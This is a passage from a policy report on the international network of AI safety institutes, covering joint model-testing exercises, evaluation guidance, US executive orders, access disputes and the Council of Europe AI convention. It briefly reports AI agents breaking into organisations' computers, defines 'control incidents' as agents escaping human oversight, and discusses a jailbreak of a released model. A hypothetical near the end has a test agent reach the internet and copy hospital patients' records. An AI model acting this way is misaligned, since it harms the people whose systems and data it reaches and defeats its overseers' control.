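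Chance affected the results more than the settings did. For 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so running each puzzle once would have given a result that depended a good deal on luck. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which can help a laboratory with a limited budget decide how many attempts to run.

Some of the puzzles were faulty. The instructions for one called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A search of the logs found signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A more capable agent might have worked around the faults, as these agents did when the testers removed one of their tools. Still, Seah and colleagues concluded that the faults may have made the models look less capable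 than they were. Underestimating a model is the more serious error in a test for dangerous abilities. They advised testers to try out settings on a few tasks first, to set the token limit beyond the point where more tokens help, and to check that every task can be solved.

### What the members agree on

Many of these lessons reappear in the eight areas of consensus from the San Diego meeting, which the AI Security Institute published in February 2026. Before a test, evaluators should set a clear objective and decide whether to measure the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should consider different languages and cultures, and check quality, for example by reading transcripts. For their conclusions to be valid, they should state their uncertainty and test under conditions that resemble real use. Afterwards they should describe their methods in enough detail for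 others to repeat the work, report each evaluation separately, and explain the main findings in terms policymakers can follow.

Few competent testers would object to any of this. The text sets no minimum number of runs and does not specify how closely an automated judge must agree with people before anyone relies on it. Two institutes could follow all eight points and still publish reading scores nine points apart, although a reader could then see why.

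The five open questions are closer to the decisions that governments face. One is whether an evaluation needs a risk model, which explains how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. A risk model ties a test to a concrete danger, but many useful tests, such as those on public question sets, do not measure risk. The other four questions concern priorities, disclosure, report templates and the testing of whole AI systems.

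### The first guidance document

According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance on automated evaluation addresses third-party evaluators, which assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance was completed for the Seoul meeting of July 2026 and builds on NIST AI 800-2, which sets out preliminary practices for tests that a program can run and mark.

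The guidance covers only existing tests that a program can grade, mainly multiple-choice questions and open questions marked against a rubric. It excludes the design of new tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, and the interpretation of results. It also excludes agents, although much of the advice applies to them. This is a conspicuous gap, because agents were the subject of the Network's largest exercise and the source of the computer break-ins of 2026. Members have said they will turn to agents next.

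Once evaluators have set an objective, they choose a test. The objective also affects how they score it. For example, a company testing a hiring tool may care most about not missing good candidates or about screening out weak ones, and those aims call for different measures. NAAIMES advises evaluators to survey the public tests available and read some of the questions themselves. They should reject a test that is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. They should also ask whether the model could have seen the questions during training, which would inflate its score. A human baseline also helps, because a score of 10% may be poor or impressive depending on how well people do on the same test.

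For comparing models, the guidance distinguishes between producing answers, which includes the wording of the prompt and settings such as temperature, and marking them. The same grader should always mark every model against the same criteria, but the way answers are produced can differ between models, depending on the aim of the test. The prompt must stay fixed if the aim is to compare how models respond to it. If the aim is to learn the most that each model can do, a single prompt may be unfair, because it may suit one model and confuse another.

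In the pilot, the gap in maths scores arose in both halves, because the token limit affected how the model produced its answers and output parsing affected how a program marked them. The teams were right to align both. The gap in reading scores arose in the first half, and the institutes would have needed a common prompt only if they had wanted to answer the same question.

Testers who do too little capability elicitation miss abilities that stay hidden under default settings, while those who do too much may tune the prompts so closely to one set of questions that the score is no longer evidence of performance on other tasks. The guidance therefore calls for evaluators to record each change they make, the reason for it and its effect on the result, so that readers can judge whether a high score came from the model or from repeated adjustments. Evaluators also have to weigh thoroughness against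 cost, and researchers have not yet settled whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice.

The last steps are writing the code, running the test, keeping logs and debugging. Logs allowed the three institutes to find the fault in the maths scores and exposed the misnamed file in the agent exercise. Neither problem could be identified from the final score alone.

### Three papers on open questions

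Singapore, Canada and France each took one of the February questions and published an answer alongside the guidance.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) starts from the fact that people usually use a model through a product that adds company documents, filters, memory and tools. A model that invents facts may get a historical date wrong, but in a customer-service chatbot it may invent a refund policy, and an agent may then pay the wrong refund. Testers should therefore access the system as its users do, reproduce its tools and filters, and isolate the test from live services. They should check an agent's steps as well as the outcome, and whether it did what it claims to have done. To set pass marks, the paper suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable however rare, and comparing the rest with an earlier version of the system or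 with human performance.

The more realistically a test reproduces one company's product, the harder it is to compare the result with other companies' results. Singapore AISI acknowledges this problem and calls for shared reporting standards, which do not yet exist.

The Canadian paper argues that testers should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but should withhold material that could help someone do harm, such as question sets on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and working methods for defeating a model's safeguards. Withholding questions also keeps them out of future training data. This is sensible, but it leaves outsiders least able to check tests of the most dangerous capabilities. If the pilot had tested knowledge of weapons instead of school maths, only the institutes could have discovered why their scores differed.

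France's institute, INESIA, advises testers who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to start by identifying the decision their work is meant to inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. A quick test can then show whether anything deserves a longer one. This is probably the most practical advice of the three for the Network's smaller members, and it would rule out much testing that produces scores but doesn't inform a decision.

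### Have the outputs changed anything?

So far, the documented effects are on the institutes' own work. The agent exercise used two automated judges because the language exercise had used only one. It also kept the judges' verdicts off the main sheet that the human graders filled in, and asked the graders to record more than a pass or fail. Singapore and South Korea have since run a joint test of agents. The prompts and scoring methods from the language exercise are available in Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, so outside testers can reuse them.

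There is no record of the tests or guidance changing what anyone else does. The AI Security Institute's July 2026 account of the guidance and the three papers does not name a developer, regulator or standards body that has changed its practices because of them. The joint test reports include advice for developers, such as training and testing models in more languages, but do not record that any developer took it.

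The design of the exercises made such effects less likely. Vij and colleagues named the two models they tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but hid which result belonged to which, so a buyer cannot tell which one answered acceptably 85.1% of the time. The agent report does not name its models. Withholding names is reasonable when the purpose is to improve methods, and it may make cooperation easier, but it also means that no company had to explain a bad score in public. The pilot and the language exercise used models that anyone could already download, so neither exercise could have influenced the decision to release them.

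The influence of regulators and standards bodies on the Network is easier to trace than the Network's influence on them. The Network took much of its guidance from NIST, a national standards agency. It also cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already required evaluations to be valid and reproducible when the guidance appeared. Their agreement on this point is therefore not evidence that the Network changed European rules.

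It is too early to call the guidance a failure. It was little more than four months old in early December 2026, and standards bodies often take years to adopt anything, though the older exercises have had more time. If the guidance does acquire legal weight, the most direct route is probably through the EU AI Office, which both contributes to the Network's methods and enforces the AI Act. The Office could ask a developer to test a model as the Network recommends, and the developer would have a reason to comply.

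## Why has the network not gone further?

The Network can publish good advice on testing, but it cannot make anyone follow it, and it has no part in deciding whether a model is safe to release. Two of its members, Britain and the United States, have done much more together than all ten members have done as a group. In 2026 the American government showed that it could easily interrupt their joint work too.

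### What the Network lacks

The founding texts give the Network no right of access to any model. UK AISI and US CAISI have access by consent, and the EU AI Office has it by law, but their access does not extend to the other members. If the Office required a company to give it access to a model, the mission statement would not entitle the Australian or Kenyan government to see the results.

There is no record of all ten members testing an unreleased model together. They have not all tested a released model together either. Three institutes ran the first joint exercise, and the United States did not take part in the other two.

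Members have no common capability threshold. They have not even agreed on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, and without a risk model it is hard to say what score should cause alarm.

The Network also has no system for sharing incident reports. The nearest equivalent is a set of ten voluntary practices for developers that three US agencies issued in October 2026: NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises the practices, which run from preparation to recovery and end with telling the government.

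The practices define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's rules or escape human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent obeying an attacker's hidden instruction falls outside the definition, because someone did instruct it. Near misses have a separate category. Other members could sensibly start by adopting these definitions, but for now the practices are national. If an American company's agent breaks into an Australian government system, the Australian institute has no agreed channel in the Network for hearing about it.

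Finally, the Network lacks the power to delay a release. Of the member bodies, only the EU AI Office can order changes to a model, and that power comes from EU law, not from the Network. The US government forced two models offline in June 2026, but it used its own export-control law.

### What Britain and the United States did together

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. UK AISI had its own arrangements with both companies. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with each institute running its own tests, and gave the companies their findings before release. They measured what the models could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and for Claude they also tested the safeguards.

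Work of this kind has changed products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that US CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The Network's own exercises have produced no comparable result.

British access to American models required the company to offer the model and the American government to leave it free to do so. For more than a year, the second condition attracted little attention because the American government was a partner in the tests, but no treaty guaranteed it.

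### Why the other members did not follow

The most direct explanation is that developers grant access to their models voluntarily. A developer that shows an unreleased model to a tester risks leaking trade secrets, and the risk is greater with ten testers than with two. The company gains little from the extra eight, especially if they would repeat the same tests. Only the company can grant access, so UK AISI cannot pass its own on to other institutes, and a bilateral arrangement does not automatically become multilateral.

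Secrecy also limits cooperation. Governments share their most sensitive findings, such as ways to defeat a model's safeguards, with partners they trust to protect them. The Network includes an intelligence-linked British institute, a centre at a Singaporean university and a Kenyan member with no announced institute, so there is probably little that all ten members can safely see. This is an inference, since the members have not explained what they withhold from one another.

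Unequal budgets explain why some members test little, but not why the Network has no powers. Japan's institute, with about 23 staff, could not match UK AISI's programme of tests, and most of the smaller institutes would struggle to examine every major release. But US CAISI has had better access to models than some richer institutes, on about an eighth of the British budget.

China's absence also weakens the case for binding thresholds, since rules that applied only to members would not bind Chinese developers. Fear of losing ground to China has already limited what the US government asks of its own companies. When President Trump refused to sign an early version of his AI security order on 21 May 2026, he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting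 of Top AI Models*. Competition with China is a much weaker argument against sharing incident reports, since sharing them need not slow developers down.

### The June order and the secret benchmarks

The AI safety order that Trump signed on 2 June followed an alarm about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would restrict its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit security flaws. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, the draft that Trump rejected in May would have given the government up to 90 days to review advanced models. The version he signed allowed up to 30 days.

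Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), security agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

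The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may happen well before its public release. Many news reports described them as a period before public release. A foreign institute hoping for early access might therefore have to wait until the Americans have finished.

The process covers few models. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, said officials meant it only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber abilities, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, was glad that the order avoided mandatory licensing but warned that an administration could use the process to punish companies for political reasons. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had a similar worry about the discretion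 it gives the NSA's director, as CBN reported.

For partner institutes, the documented change is in who runs the American side. According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, the Treasury and the security agencies lead the work, while NIST, the home of US CAISI, has only a consultative role. The order does not mention foreign institutes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the order as giving the US government an exclusive first look. That is a fair reading of the sequence, but the framework is voluntary, and the order does not forbid a company from showing London a model on the same day as Washington.

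By 3 August the administration had finished the framework but would not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The Network's most powerful member therefore has a capability threshold that the other nine cannot compare with their own measurements using public information. Some allied officials may have seen the threshold through intelligence channels, but there is no public evidence of this.

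### US CAISI stops publishing its assessments

In the week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told US CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. The article, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said the institute was still evaluating models internally. The White House had also told the institute to take down a May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

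The institute was already unsettled. In April the White House had asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days into the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A successor lasted only a few months. OpenAI, one of the companies the institute tests, publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities.

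US CAISI did stop publishing reports, although the halt may not have been complete. ABC News reported that members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, yet US CAISI did publish an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. Either that report came before the instruction to stop, or the instruction had exceptions. Partner institutes lost a public source of results to check their own against. It is not known whether they still receive American findings privately.

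### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected partners in cyber defence. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. On 12 June, in a letter quoted by RUSI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). It could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

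The government was concerned that users could "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) noted that Amazon and other companies had warned about this. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and could also be found by other public models. It added that the directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026). No independent tester publicly settled the disagreement.

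In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick wrote that the company had taken steps with the government to address the risks, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models* in the Financial Express.

*US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, reported that the government had also ordered OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners. This may be a second case, but one brief report is weak evidence that the government applied the policy across the industry.

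Taken literally, the June directive covered foreign staff at every partner institute. It clearly affected ordinary users, but no public record shows whether UK AISI had to interrupt its tests, so its effect on the institutes is an inference. Key argued that Britain now had to plan for losing the best models without notice, and Digital Watch called reliance on American providers a strategic vulnerability. Both were warning about the future. The controls ended within three weeks, but the government that imposed them could do so again.

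### Britain loses early access, then regains it

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI early access, although similar American organisations had it. The institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on the Financial Times. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, but the institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

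Anthropic did not explain its decision. The White House's reported request to withhold new models from British testers is a plausible reason, but no report shows that it was the actual one. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed its decision to block British testing. UK AISI was soon examining the latest models again.

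Britain was coordinating the Network throughout, but that role gave it no grounds to demand the model or even an explanation, because the United States had broken no promise to the other members.

### The September order and the industry accord

On 29 September Trump signed the order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. Its main documented effect for partner institutes is on vocabulary. The accord he signed the same day with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI is more substantive.

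Each company promised internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, a team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to see that the company fixes any problems (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The one-page text sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the text suggests it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

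Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). An outside auditor is a useful addition if it is independent. But the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complained that same month that claims about AI safety still relied entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they had selected. An auditor hired by the company may be open to the same complaint.

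The administration has since added deadlines. On 3 December officials met the signatories, who agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

None of the four measures gives a role to a government institute, American or foreign, so the accord has had no documented effect on the Network's members. It could still help them indirectly, because the Network wrote its first guidance for third-party evaluators, and the new auditors will be third-party evaluators. There is no sign yet that the auditors will adopt this guidance, but if they did, the Network's methods would reach the leading American companies without any government imposing them.

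### US CAISI in December 2026

At the beginning of December the American institute still exists and belongs to the Network, but it is weaker than a year earlier. The head of NIST is standing in as its director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported.

President Trump's attention is now on a body separate from US CAISI. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is unclear how the two bodies will divide the work.

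The institute still publishes guidance on how to test models, but it has largely stopped publishing what its own tests found. It helped write the October practices on incidents, and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using AI. Other institutes can use the methods, but they can no longer check them against fresh American results, as they could in the Network's first exercise.

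### Is a measurement forum enough?

Critics of the Network argue that a forum for comparing measurements cannot manage serious risk, and events in 2026 supported their case. When AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, the Network had no procedure for warning its members. When the US government and Anthropic disagreed over how serious a jailbreak was, there is no record that anyone asked the Network, although shared testing ought to help answer such questions. The Network also could not protect its coordinator's access to a new model.

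All of this shows that the Network does not manage risk, but it is weaker evidence that its members could have built something that does. The United States would have had to agree to any right of access to American models, and in June its president ruled out mandatory licensing even by his own government. If the Network had insisted on such a right, the United States, its most important member, would probably have left or never joined. On incident reporting, the critics have the better argument, because the Seoul Statement already mentioned it, it requires no power over companies, and the US government now recommends that developers report incidents domestically.

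Defenders of the network's narrow technical remit reply that it keeps the United States in the network. Consistent with this, the country has stayed through a change of president and two changes of its institute's name, even while the new president was rejecting common AI rules at the United Nations. But no one can know whether it would have left a more ambitious body. It has also participated selectively, missing two joint exercises, one on harmful requests and one on agents. The evidence of its continued membership is therefore stronger than the evidence of its full cooperation.

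They also claim that any treaty would need the shared methods that the Network is building. The first joint exercise supports this. If a treaty had imposed duties on any model scoring above 93% on the maths test, the institutes' original scores would have made Llama 3.1 subject to those duties in Britain and the United States but not in Singapore. Governments could have spent months accusing one another of cheating when the discrepancy came from a program that misread the answers. RUSI also wants shared benchmarks and processes for deciding who may use frontier models, and when.

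The Network has agreed on methods mainly where the stakes are low. Its first guidance covers neither agents nor uplift, and the benchmarks that matter most to the US government are secret. The November draft may narrow that gap by giving members a common way to measure uplift, if the Network builds on it as it did on an earlier NIST document. Members would still have to agree on how much uplift is too much and what a government should do when a model exceeds that limit.

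## Which international commitments on AI already exist, and which of them bind?

Most international commitments on AI are pledges, and a government or company that breaks one risks embarrassment but no legal consequence. The Council of Europe has produced a treaty, but it was not in force in early December 2026. The European Union's AI Act binds frontier developers, including foreign ones, but it is a regional law and places no obligations on governments outside the EU.

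### What governments signed at the summits

The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and no government at the summit publicly refused. Few later texts on AI safety have had both American and Chinese support. The endorsers agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that they should study the danger together. The declaration created no duties beyond a plan to meet again.

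In Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration alongside the Statement of Intent that led to the Network. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said that, in time for the following summit, they would work on thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, for example because it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. The following summit ended without any agreed thresholds, but the ministers had only stated an intention, so none of them had broken a legal duty.

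That summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. Signing would not have created a legal duty, so the refusals suggest that governments care about the political meaning of these texts, though they don't show that anyone keeps the pledges.

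The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 had the longest list of supporters. When India published it, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China, and no leading AI power had publicly refused. Yet Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it relied on voluntary initiatives and required nothing specific of anyone. Several AI companies also promised to share aggregated data on how people use their products and to test models in more languages. Both measures are useful, but they have little to do with the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley.

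### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made more specific promises than governments did. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai.

Each company promised to decide in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit.

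An outsider can easily check whether a company has published a safety framework. Late in 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation in Paris, assessed the frameworks that twelve of the 20 signatories had published since the Seoul summit. The study included none from the other eight. The twelve scored between 8% and 35% against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. These scores are low, but SaferAI chose a demanding standard, and they measure only the quality of the documents, not how carefully the companies behave.

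Conduct is harder to check, as a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. Google released the model in March 2025 and published an account of its safety testing some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google said it was honouring them. The commitments name no one to settle such disputes, and no official body appears to have audited the signatories individually. Outsiders are least able to verify the most important promise, not to develop a model that is too dangerous, because each company sets its own threshold for danger and measures its own models against it.

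### The Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of large democracies, began the Hiroshima Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October it issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, with eleven recommended actions, such as testing models before release and publicly reporting their limitations.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy economies, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies and other developers answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. More than 50 countries and regions support the process through a Friends Group, but their support does not oblige their companies to report.

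Customers can use the reports to compare what developers say about themselves. But no one inspects the developers to check their answers, and a developer can stop reporting without penalty.

### The first treaty on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It produced the first international treaty devoted to AI in general, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty is meant to stop AI from undermining rights and democratic institutions, and it has no special rules for frontier models.

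In 2019 a committee began studying whether such a treaty was feasible, and a successor committee negotiated the text from 2022. According to the Council of Europe, all its members took part, together with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. China did not take part. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities, industry and international organisations also contributed. Ministers adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Nine states, including Britain and the United States, signed that day, as did the EU.

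The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights and protect democratic processes. Those measures must respect principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. A country whose laws already meet these requirements may not need to change them.

Some duties are more specific. If an AI system helps a welfare office refuse someone a benefit, and the system can significantly affect human rights, that person must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. Where appropriate, people should also know when they are dealing with an AI system.

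Article 16, on risk, is the part of the treaty closest to AI safety as the institutes understand it. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. Each party must also assess whether it needs to ban or suspend uses that it considers incompatible with those values, but a party that decides against a ban has still complied.

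### The choice over private companies

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, including every leading frontier developer when it trains and sells its own models, each state can either apply the convention's main principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

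By late October 2026, three signatories had declared how they would cover private companies, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Norway will apply the convention's principles and duties to them. The EU will do the same through the AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have not declared a choice, and would have to make one if they ratified.

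Critics consider this choice the treaty's main weakness. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls it a "get-out clause" for the private sector. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private activity to limit the convention's effect, although he thinks its flexible, technology-neutral principles make it more robust. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, because even a state that chooses other measures must address the risks from private companies. But the treaty sets no minimum for those measures, so another government would struggle to prove them inadequate.

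### What the convention leaves out

Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

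These gaps are large for frontier AI. Governments worry most about models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and they increasingly treat such abilities as a national security issue. The American order of June 2026, for instance, put the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". If the United States ratified the convention, it could plausibly argue that the security exclusion covered this work.

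The rule on reservations looks much stricter. The only reservation a party may make is one that lets a federal state adapt its duties to the division of power between its central and regional governments. The rule still constrains governments little, because the duties themselves leave so much room for choice.

### Who would check compliance

Once the convention is in force, the parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and propose amendments. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies.

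The conference will have no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party can also withdraw, with effect after a little more than three months.

National oversight could matter more. Every party must have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to supervise compliance. A well-funded regulator might achieve a lot with that mandate, but its powers over a developer would come from national law.

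### Is the convention in force?

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*.

On 23 October, the Treaty Database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, but only the EU had ratified the treaty. No further ratification had been reported by early December.

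The convention cannot have been in force in early December 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after that condition is met. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October, the three months would have ended on 24 January and the convention would have entered into force on 1 February 2027.

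The EU's ratification would count towards the five the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, so the missing ratifications must come mainly from the 15 other Council members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which together have well under a million people, could bring the convention into force if all four ratified. That would start the work of the conference and bind the EU, but it would not bind the United States, which has signed but not ratified, or China, which has done neither.

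The delay is partly procedural, since ratification can require a vote in parliament, talks between ministries and new laws, whereas a signature requires much less. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, adds a more political explanation. Governments may hesitate because the conference would begin to interpret the treaty and build shared expectations about how to apply it, and they already get credit for having signed. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal.

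Both explanations are plausible, but neither has much direct evidence, since governments rarely admit to signing for show. A two-year wait is not unusual for a treaty, but it is a bad sign that no state has ratified this one, given how much freedom the text leaves them.

### One training run under the convention

Suppose a London company called Larkfield begins training a model that will take 5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). Suppose also that the convention is in force, and that Britain has ratified it and made the same choice as Norway about private companies.

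Larkfield can start the training run without permission. The convention does not require the company to notify the British government, or Britain to notify the other parties. The convention has no compute or capability threshold, so the size of the run makes no difference. Its research exclusion would normally cover training a model that nobody can yet use.

Then, during an internal test, one of Larkfield's agents reaches the internet and copies patients' records from a hospital. The research exclusion probably no longer applies, because the testing interfered with the patients' privacy. Britain would need measures to manage such risks and provide remedies for the patients. It should also exchange relevant information with other parties "as appropriate", but there is no deadline for reporting the incident. The patients would bring any claim under British law, because the convention puts its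 duties on Britain, not Larkfield.

Britain must require testing before a model is released, where appropriate. The convention does not specify which test to use or what result would be too dangerous, and it gives neither UK AISI nor any foreign institute a right to examine the model. If the tests showed the model could help someone produce a nerve agent, Britain would have to consider the threat to human life. Britain would still decide whether to allow the release, and the other parties could not overrule it.

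After release, whether the convention applies to the model depends on who uses it. The convention applies in full if a welfare ministry uses the model to judge claims, but does not apply if the army uses it to plan operations.

If Larkfield were in California, the United States would have no obligations at any of these stages beyond the general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, because it has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

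### Why EU law reaches foreign developers

The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in all 27 member states. Unlike a treaty, it can place duties on companies without the consent of their home governments. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept this rule.

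A Japanese carmaker must meet European safety rules for the cars it sells in Europe, and Japan does not have to ratify anything first. Similarly, Larkfield must follow the AI Act if it offers its model to European customers, even though Britain has left the EU.

European officials can fine a foreign developer and order its model off the European market. They cannot stop the company from selling the model in America or Asia, and the American government has no duty to help them. Their leverage depends on how much the company values its European customers. The largest developers probably value them a great deal, but a company could release its best model only outside Europe.

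### What the most capable models must do now

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which puts it in the strictest class, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model below that threshold in this class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets the condition or is expected to, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*.

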